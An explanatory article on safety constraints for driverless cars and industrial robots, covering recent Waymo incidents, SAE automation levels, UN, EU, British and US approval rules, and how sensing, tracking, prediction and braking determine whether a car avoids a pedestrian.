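# Safety constraints on driverless cars and factory robots: pedestrian avoidance and human oversight

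## What the constraints are and which machines they cover

Safety constraints on driverless cars and factory robots are limits set in advance on what those machines may do near people. Legislatures and regulators write some into law, committees of engineers write others into technical standards, and companies write many into their own software and operating manuals. The limits govern how fast a machine may move, how close it may come to a person, what it must stop for and whether someone has to watch it.

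On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and ran across the road between that car and the SUV in front of it. An empty robotaxi coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo, which runs the car, put its speed at impact below 6 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

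In factories, a robot arm works inside a cage. When a worker opens the gate, a switch on it (an interlock) cuts the power and the arm stops. *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine ISHN, describes a plant where opening a gate switched the power off but did not lock it off. An employee who went in to free a jammed robot arm tripped a light-beam sensor. The robot ran through its cycle, struck the employee's arm and injected it with grease.

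Neither the gate switch nor the car made a moral decision. People had decided earlier, in effect, that 17 mph was an acceptable speed past a line of parents dropping off children, and that an open gate should cut the power without locking it off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the Santa Monica crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. It also plans to examine the system's "intended behavior" in school zones, which means the behavior Waymo's engineers intended.

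### Machines that act according to ethics

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, with their three laws, are explicit ethical agents. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

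The gate switch is plainly an implicit agent. The robotaxi is one too, even though its software continually chooses among options. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, a technology-news article, lists what goes into those choices, namely the car's speed and direction, the movements of others, the type of road surface and the grip. None of these is an ethical principle. If engineers make the software weigh a pedestrian's safety more heavily than a passenger's comfort, that weight is an ethical principle in numerical form, but the principle belongs to the engineers and the car only applies the number. No robotaxi is therefore an explicit agent in Moor's sense, because explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it.

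Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who work on machine ethics, instead distinguish machines by how much their designers can foresee. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach defines a machine as having operational morality to the extent that its designers can predict every situation it will meet and build in the response. Once they can no longer predict how it will behave with new inputs, the machine needs functional morality, meaning that it must process moral considerations itself when it chooses what to do.

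The gate switch is again easy to classify by this test, because the gate is either open or shut and the designer anticipated both. The car is harder to classify. City streets produce more situations than any team can list, so Waymo's engineers have passed the point at which Wallach thought functional morality would become necessary, yet the car has none. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) called the driverless trains of their day "ethically oblivious", a phrase that still suits the cars. They thought this was dangerous. They argued that a machine that does harm unknowingly is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that this does not protect the person it hurts. They concluded that a complex machine has to recognise possible harm and choose accordingly. Moor also thought that implicit agents were not enough.

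The industry has mostly restricted the situations in which the machines may work rather than making the machines more aware. It keeps people on hand for some of the situations outside those limits.

### Who must watch the road

For road vehicles, the restriction is called the operational design domain, which means the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE International that also defines the "dynamic driving task". ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, explains that this task includes all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic but excludes strategic effort, such as deciding where to go. An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that performs the whole task while it is switched on.

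J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Drives, within its operational design domain | ADS | Fallback user, on request |
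| 4 | Drives, within its operational design domain | ADS | ADS |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | ADS | ADS |

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) applies the term ADS only from Level 3 upward. Level 2 causes most of the confusion because the car may steer and brake for long stretches while the human remains the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which follows the car ahead and keeps to the lane on a congested freeway. The driver must still monitor the road and be ready to take control at any time. At Level 3, the person in the seat may look away but must take over when the ADS prompts them to, and is therefore called a fallback user. At Level 4, nobody has to take over. If the ADS cannot continue,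 it must bring the vehicle to a stable state, usually a stop, which J3016 calls a "minimal risk condition" and newer texts call a mitigated risk condition. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, so the driver's seat in Santa Monica was empty by design.

A level describes the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. An earlier edition of the SAE International document gave the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person is still the driver, though a neglectful one. Likewise, a Level 2 feature does not become Level 3 when the driver looks at a phone. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that levels apply to features, not vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The level indicates who has to watch the road, and a higher one does not guarantee better driving.

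In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the numbered levels, and found a gap between what the scheme offers and what these groups understand and need. They also found that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise, which may be why this one is still used despite criticism.

### Robots, cells and shared workspaces

OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, defines industrial robots as "programmable multifunctional mechanical devices" that move materials, parts or tools through varied programmed motions (quoted in AIHA's *Updated Information on Robot System Safety Published in OSHA Manual*, 2021). A robot cell is the robot together with its tools, the machinery around it and the safeguards that enclose them. A collaborative application is a task designed so that a person may share the workspace while the robot moves.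 "Collaborative" describes the task rather than the robot, since the same arm may be safe to stand beside when it hands over plastic caps but unsafe when it holds a blade.

These definitions leave out many machines that most people would call robots. The latest revision of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), excludes household, medical and military robots and any that the public can get near. It also does not cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

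### Four kinds of constraint

Some constraints are physical limits, such as a fence around a robot. Fencing with interlocked gates is the most common safeguard for robots, according to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018). A fence works even when the robot's software locates people incorrectly.

A behavioural rule instead prescribes what the machine must do in a given situation. Texas law, for example, requires a driver to stop for a stopped school bus that is showing its visual signals, and to remain stopped. The rule is short, and compliance is easy to check from a video. Following it depends on recognising the bus and its signals, which is where the failures in Austin, described below, occurred.

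A constraint can also be a required human role. A Level 2 driver, for example, must watch the road, so the car's safety depends partly on the driver's attention.

The last kind of constraint sets a required level of performance without specifying how to achieve it. For example, Microsoft's own rules for robot cells, *Robot Safety Basics*, cover the pressure-sensitive mats that stop a robot when somebody steps on them. A mat must detect a 30 kg weight on a disc 80 mm across, placed anywhere on its surface. The UN rules of 2026 also set a performance requirement, measuring an ADS against a competent and careful human driver, but this is far harder to test.

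Real systems combine these constraints, and the combination can fail even when one part works. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

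### Law, standard and company policy

Constraints also differ in force depending on who imposes them. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state, after three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The vehicles may still use city streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The order has the force of law, so Waymo cannot lift it, and the DMV will do so only on evidence that the cars can handle such situations.

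At about the same time, Waymo voluntarily suspended its freeway service in other states, a company policy it can reverse when it chooses. The record of such reversals is not encouraging. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over construction zones. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after the corrective work.

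A recall falls between the two. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 was voluntary, but the regulator can check whether the remedy worked. In November 2026 NHTSA opened such a check on 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after the software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo said it had received no citations since March.

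Technical standards bind a company only through a law, a regulator or a contract. In the United States, OSHA has no specific standard for industrial robots. ISHN's *Machine safeguarding for robotics* explains that OSHA looks at whether the employer meets the industry's own standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06. The underlying legal requirement is a broad duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. An employer can therefore depart from R15.06, but after an injury would probably have to show that it had met this duty in some other way.

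### When a component breaks

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions work, or fail safely, when components fail. Engineers work out how each part can break and what would happen to a person nearby, then design the system so that a single fault does not remove the protection. They can wire a gate switch so that a cut cable has the same effect as an open gate. They can also duplicate parts. Waymo's cars have backup computing and braking to bring them to a safe stop if the primary system fails, according to BGR, and Zoox, a robotaxi company that Amazon owns, adds an independent emergency brake. A stop intended to be safe can still hurt someone. The same article describes whiplash and sprains among test drivers from hard braking, and some of the abrupt stops followed a total shutdown of the autonomous system over an internal fault. Functional safety also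 doesn't help much when every part works but the judgement is wrong, as may have happened when the car passed the bus in Austin.

### Machines without an overseer

Level 2 cars need a human overseer who watches and can step in, but not all of these machines do. The Santa Monica robotaxi had no safety operator aboard, and the remote assistant in Michigan was not driving it. The NTSB uses "remote assistance" to mean giving information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. The ADS alone was responsible for braking for the girl. The assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

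Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the truck developer Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. US regulators have granted an exemption that lets Level 4 trucks stopped on a highway shoulder use warning beacons on the cab instead of the usual warning triangles, which a driver would have to set out.

The safeguards in a fenced factory cell work without a supervisor. A light curtain sends a stop signal whenever something blocks its beams, and a robot can run behind its fence with nobody in the room. People still have to maintain the safeguards and decide when the robot may restart, but neither job requires continuous oversight.

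Permit changes can alter where a human must be present. After the DMV's order, Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Its cars therefore now need a person in the driver's seat on California freeways, but not on city streets.

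## What the law requires of a driverless vehicle

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards, adopted two regulations for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS): Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Both require an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither sets a single number for that benchmark. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the maker must instead present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

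### Two regulations and their legal force

The two texts share a technical foundation and cover systems from Level 3 upward. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, their legal force differs because they belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. There, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and the other members recognise the approval. Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members should at least begin that process, and a country that concludes it cannot adopt the text must tell WP.29 why in writing.

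Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News reported in June that the rules would probably take effect within about a month. The 1958 treaty gives governments six months to object, and the United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. A government that has objected by then need not apply it.

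At the same session, WP.29 amended roughly 90 older regulations. Many assumed a driver with conventional controls, and the amendments let vehicles without them comply.

### What the vehicle must do on the road

The guidance for the UN rules divides driving into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. An older EU regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), makes the same division and defines each term. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and uneventful, and make up most driving. Critical scenarios include very improbable events and conditions beyond the system's abilities, such as heavy rain or a low sun that dazzles the cameras. In a failure scenario, part of the automated driving system or of the vehicle has broken.

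In normal driving, the automated driving system must obey traffic law and must not disrupt other traffic unreasonably. Almost any manoeuvre makes other road users adjust, so in April 2026 Britain proposed wording to clarify that the second duty still allows a car to join from an on-ramp, slow for a traffic light or wait to turn across oncoming vehicles. The proposal is on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the documents behind UN vehicle rules.

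When a situation turns critical, the automated driving system (ADS) must avoid hitting anything relevant to safety. A collision during testing does not automatically disqualify an application. SAE International's proposed wording for the guidance would require the maker to find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed to the collision, to show before approval how the final system addresses that cause.

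After a failure, the ADS must reach a mitigated risk condition, though a Level 3 system may first ask the fallback user to take over. Three months after the vote, Britain tabled a paper on what remained unclear about this duty. GlobalAutoRegs lists the open questions, which include how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what the vehicle must do once it has stopped. The last question matters because a car stopped in a live lane is stable but not necessarily safe.

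Late in the process, in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed widening whom the ADS has to protect by adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Colleagues replied that an annex already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter to a later meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

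### The safety case and the company behind it

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The safety management system consists of the maker's procedures for keeping the automated driving system safe from design through to retirement. Auditors check that it exists and works. They assess the company, on the reasoning that an organisation that handles hazards badly will sooner or later produce a bad update, even if this year's software is good.

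A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that an ADS will not drive past a school bus while children are boarding. The argument would be that the ADS recognises the bus, reads its signals and stays stopped until they turn off. Each of these steps needs evidence, perhaps from simulations of buses in poor light, test-track trials and records of real driving. The Waymo car in Austin drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, so a sound safety case for it would also need to cover the assistants, including how often they are wrong. The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions of the UN rules do not address.

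Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the maker must also show that its virtual tests are credible. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed guidance wording that would allow these tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it. Tests beyond the domain show how the ADS behaves in conditions its designers excluded.

Once vehicles are on sale, the maker must monitor how they perform and report significant safety events, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder. Crashes are rare, so waiting for them is a slow way to discover that a fleet is unsafe. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 looked for earlier signs in SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary human driving. Using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the researchers tested how well simple measurements distinguished crashes from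 normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results are promising, but the drivers were human, and an automated driving system may behave differently before a crash.

### Turning a good driver into a test

"Competent and careful" describes a person, and the draft guidance leaves the maker to translate it into something an engineer can measure. The maker must explain how it determined and applied the concept and allowed for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes two families of method, which a maker may combine: comparing the ADS with a reference driver and looking for the behaviours of a good driver. The proposed wording does not presume that either is better.

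A reference driver is a model of a human, for example one with a set reaction time and a set braking force. Engineers put the model and the ADS into the same situation and compare the results. For a driver at speed v who reacts after time t and then brakes at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the modelled driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), that driver stops in about 23 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the distance is about 33 metres. If a child is in the road 28 metres ahead, the quicker driver stops in time and the slower one hits the child at nearly 19 mph. An ADS that hits the child at 15 mph would therefore pass when compared with the slower driver but fail when compared with the quicker one. These numbers are illustrative, but any maker using this method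 has to choose some, and that choice decides much of what "careful" means.

If the maker bases its model on records of real drivers, the choice of drivers matters just as much. Data from everyone on the road include the driving of people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The guidance calls for "appropriate selection" of such data but does not specify which drivers to include.

Comparing a driverless car with a reference driver has another weakness if the comparison begins only when the hazard appears. In Santa Monica, such a test would cover how quickly a good driver would have braked from 17 mph once the girl came into view, but not whether a good driver would have been going that fast past a line of cars outside a school.

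A behaviour-based method can test for that, because adjusting speed to the surroundings is part of good driving. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering such a method for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines the competent and careful driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, and compares the system's driving with human standards, category by category. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, describes this method and a similar British scheme, in which officials have adapted the framework that examiners use in ordinary driving tests. However, an examiner sees a limited amount of driving, and an ADS could drive impeccably for a week and still mishandle something that happens once in a million miles.

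The maker also has considerable freedom over how much testing to do. For tests of how an ADS falls back after a failure, the European Commission proposed guidance that encourages makers to explain their choice and number of scenarios. The same proposal removed references to statistical methods for judging sample size. Another proposal mentions an international standard for competent test laboratories but states that nobody has to be accredited under it. The guidance cannot add obligations to the regulations. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent the guidance to WP.29 for the session of 16–20 November 2026.

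### The European Union's narrower permission

The EU acted before the UN, with a 2022 regulation that allows approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, running on a fixed route between two hubs, and parking themselves. Approval covers the vehicle's design but not its access to roads, because member states keep the power to regulate where such vehicles operate.

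The EU defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. As worded, this test is easier to meet than the UN benchmark, because manual driving includes careless driving. Because the test uses overall risk, a fleet that made its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe could still meet it.

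EU law still limits the number of driverless vehicles. The 2022 scheme capped registrations at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, and the Commission planned to have rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap, but only for self-parking vehicles. Covington's lawyers expect the EU to add the UN regulation to its own approval system soon.

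The UN drafters mostly avoided prescriptive rules, but the parking rules are prescriptive. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its path, which is a stricter requirement than matching a careful human driver. Testers place an object in the car's way behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and at the bottom of one, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. The maker specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the test object represents that user, so the test depends partly on the maker's own specification.

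### Britain's choice of behaviours over numbers

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which they will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without. Ministers must also publish a report each year on how authorised vehicles are performing.

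The English and Scottish Law Commissions, which review the law for the government, put forward three candidates for the benchmark: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents said all three were too low, and some insisted that any standard must be measurable. When the government later proposed the first candidate, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% disagreed. The draft statement of June 2026 keeps that standard and adds ten principles, such as responding proactively to hazards and adapting to the weather.

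According to the Department for Transport, a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. Vehicles that meet the standard should therefore make the roads safer if they replace average driving. This is less certain if they replace bus journeys or add new trips, so the Act's second aim may be worth checking separately.

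The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, and decided against it. It doubts that early British fleets will be large enough to prove anything statistically, and the arithmetic supports that view. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>, which falls below 5% when n exceeds about 3/r. So if careful drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive some 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. Waymo's record up to January 2025, which the department cites, covers 56.7 million miles. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so their rates can be estimated sooner, but a minister deciding whether to authorise a new vehicle has hardly any mileage from which to estimate these rates or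 the rate of deaths.

The draft improves on the EU's definition in one respect. Its sixth principle says that vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so making passengers safer would not be enough to justify such an increase for pedestrians. The draft does not define how large an increase counts as disproportionate.

### The United States and China

American regulators mostly act after a vehicle is on the road. NHTSA does not approve vehicle types in advance. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency investigates defects and oversees recalls, as it has with Waymo's software for handling school buses. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026. In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the UN text was feasible, whether it conflicted with existing federal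 standards and how it might affect innovation. In July it began a separate update of its own voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and road works. The comment period runs until July 2027.

The states decide whether a company may operate at all. California's rules of 28 April 2026 combine several of the approaches above. They cover test mileage and safety cases during permitting, and notices of noncompliance and targeted restrictions once vehicles are in use.

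The mileage requirement is easy to check, but the distance a company has driven is weak evidence of how well its vehicles drive. By the calculation above, no practical test programme could establish a death rate, and a company can accumulate miles on easy roads. The requirement makes more sense as a minimum amount of experience, with the company arguing in its safety case what it learned from that experience.

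Notices of noncompliance address a gap in ordinary traffic enforcement, which relies on ticketing a driver. Targeted restrictions, such as the DMV's freeway order against Waymo, give the state an option between doing nothing and revoking a permit. They are probably more useful than suspending a whole fleet, because a regulator whose only option is suspension may hesitate until the evidence is overwhelming. But restricting one type of road works only if the failures are confined to it, and construction zones are found on city streets as well as freeways.

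China, like the United States, belongs to the 1998 agreement and may use the UN text as it sees fit. At the working party's meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers selling vehicles there may therefore face more of the fixed requirements that the UN text leaves out.

### Who decides what is safe enough

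The argument for an outcome standard is that nobody yet knows which kind of ADS will work best. A rule that prescribed particular sensors or a fixed course of tests would favour the designs that existed when officials wrote it. Makers could also tune their software to pass a published test without making it safer in general.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the company being assessed helps design the assessment. It chooses the benchmark driver, proposes the scenarios and gathers most of the evidence. Two makers could both claim to match a competent and careful driver but mean quite different things. In six workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned, members of the public moderately supported the benchmark but often found the phrase ambiguous.

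Defenders of the UN approach can respond that the manufacturer only proposes the safety benchmark. An authority reviews the safety case, audits the company, runs its own tests and can refuse approval, and later reports from the road will show if the benchmark was too lenient. This fairly answers the cruder charge that the industry will approve itself. But it relies on the authority having enough expertise to challenge a company's model, and on rules that specify what to check.

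A British paper of September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper also raised the possibility of removing the assessment section. The expertise of the authority granting an approval matters beyond its own country, because members of the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. When Switzerland asked during the drafting whether the requirements on an authority's competence would also apply to countries that merely receive an approval, Britain's representative said they would apply only to the authority that grants it. One lenient or inexperienced authority could therefore accept a weak benchmark on behalf of many countries.

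A modest remedy would be to publish the main assumptions behind each approved benchmark, such as the reference driver's reaction time, so that other authorities and outside researchers could compare them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The drafting group seems to agree, since its list of future work, drawn up before the vote, already included the safety-case requirements and a review of mutual recognition.

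## How a driverless car avoids hitting a pedestrian

Before an automated driving system (ADS) can brake for a pedestrian, its sensors have to register the person. Software then detects the person in the sensor data, tracks their movement, predicts where they will go and plans a path for the car, and the brakes carry out the plan. Each stage relies on the one before it, so an early mistake can affect every later stage. Each stage also takes time, and a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres every tenth of a second.

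### From sensor to brake

Suppose a woman in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. Cameras record her shape and colour but measure her distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance well by timing the reflections of laser pulses, but it gets fewer reflections from her the further away she is. Radar is good at measuring how fast something is approaching, but that helps little with a person walking straight across the road. Many robotaxi developers combine the three sensors because each has different weaknesses, but none of the sensors can reliably detect a person behind a parked van.

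A neural network, trained on images and laser scans that people have labelled, then marks part of the data as a pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. Engineers choose the score at which the car reacts. If they set it too high, the car will miss people in unusual postures or half hidden by a bin, and if they set it too low, it will brake for things that are not there. Truck drivers have described such false alarms from automatic emergency braking, triggered by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on bends, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article about the American braking mandate. Certain Freightliner trucks drew 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and some of those trucks stopped completely in a travel lane.

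One detection gives the woman's position but not her speed, so the software has to link successive detections into a track. If it locates her ten times a second with a typical error of 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two positions will typically be wrong by about 1.4 metres per second. That is a normal walking pace, so the software could not tell whether she was walking or standing still. Using five positions reduces the error to about 0.3 metres per second, but collecting them takes 0.4 seconds, and the car travels more than 5 metres in that time. If the detector labels her a pedestrian in one frame and a bicycle in the next, badly designed software may also treat her as a new object and discard her track, as happened before a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

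Prediction is harder because a pedestrian crossing the road may keep walking, stop at the centre line or turn back. The software usually gives each of several possible paths a probability. Most people standing at a kerb stay there until the car has passed, so a model that always predicts this will score well on average but will be wrong about the few who step out.

The planner then compares manoeuvres, such as easing off, braking hard or moving over within the lane. Engineers set how heavily it penalises each kind of outcome. A large penalty for hard braking gives passengers a smoother ride but can delay the decision to stop. The brakes also need a fraction of a second to build up pressure, and the road's grip limits how hard they can slow the car. A car whose software assumes dry asphalt will begin braking too late on a wet street, even if every earlier stage worked.

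### Darkness, children and reflective clothing

Most public measurements of pedestrian detection come from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. They indicate how hard the problem is, but are a poor guide to how any particular robotaxi performs, since many robotaxis carry more sensors, including lidar, which emits its own light.

Pedestrians are still difficult to avoid in the dark. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In October 2026 Tesla extended the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it had not gone later because it was still trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles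 Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Tesla had in effect dealt with a weakness in detection by narrowing the operational design domain. A kitten is much smaller than a child, but a child in grey clothes on an unlit street poses a similar problem of contrast.

Reflective clothing makes people easier for human drivers to see, but it can make them harder for software to detect. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, drove three cars at night towards an adult dummy in various outfits. Two of the three often failed to slow when the dummy wore reflective material, while the third avoided it in almost every run. Bright strips may break up the human outline that the detector has learned. The difference between the cars suggests that makers can fix this. The problem matters because road workers and police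 officers wear such clothing and are among the people most likely to be standing in a traffic lane at night.

Children are smaller than adults and appear less often in the images used to train detectors. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight research detectors on street photographs and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. These detectors worked on single images, so they could not use tracking to recover someone missed in one frame. In 2019 the American motoring organisation AAA tested whole cars by having a child dummy dart out from between two parked cars in front of vehicles travelling at 20 mph. The vehicles hit it in 89% of runs. Better systems have since replaced those, but poor detection may not have been the only cause of the collisions. When a child comes out from behind a car a few metres away, there may be too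 little road left to stop.

### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts. Before the brakes act, the car travels a distance vt, where v is its speed and t is the reaction time. For an automated driving system, t is the combined delay of all the stages from sensor to brake. The car then slows at a constant rate a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The total stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), the same formula as for a reference driver.

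The table shows the calculation for a car that has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and decelerates at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one. Both deceleration figures are round, illustrative values.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance, dry road | Total, dry road | Total, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (8.9 m/s) | 4.5 m | 5.7 m | 10 m | 14 m |
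| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 8.9 m | 22.8 m | 32 m | 49 m |

Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it travels before it starts braking and quadruples the distance it travels while braking. Faster software can shorten only the first distance. Even an automated driving system (ADS) with no delay would need almost 23 metres to stop from 40 mph on a dry road.

If the person is closer than the stopping distance, the car hits them at a speed u, where

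$$u^2 = v^2 - 2as$$

and s is the distance over which the car was able to brake. Small differences in approach speed can produce large differences in u. With a person 25 metres ahead on the dry road, the car in the table would stop from 30 mph with about 5 metres to spare. From 40 mph it would hit them at about 22 mph.

### Automatic emergency braking and its tests

Automatic emergency braking is simpler than an automated driving system (ADS). It leaves the driving to a person and applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Regulators have written pedestrian tests for it, so it is the most clearly specified part of pedestrian avoidance.

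The US standard for automatic emergency braking is FMVSS 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its requirements. The system must apply the brakes for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph and for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph. It must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. To pass the tests, the car must avoid the pedestrian dummy altogether, not just slow down before hitting it. The dummies cross from either side, stand in the car's path or walk along it. The test closest to the Santa Monica case uses a child dummy that comes out from behind parked vehicles, and it is run only in daylight.

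UN Regulation No. 152, which many members of the 1958 agreement apply to cars and light vans, is less strict. The system must work at least between 20 and 60 km/h (12 and 37 mph). In the pedestrian test, an unobstructed dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight. The current version requires a car to avoid the dummy at speeds up to roughly 40 km/h, and only to reduce the speed of impact above that. A car can therefore pass without being tested on pedestrians at night or pedestrians who emerge from behind a van.

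The stricter American tests are due to become compulsory for major manufacturers on 1 September 2029 and for small-volume ones a year later. After carmakers petitioned against the rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended it slightly. It corrected an error in the test with the obstructed pedestrian, clarified the warning signals and refused most of the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025, and the court has had the case on hold since February 2025.

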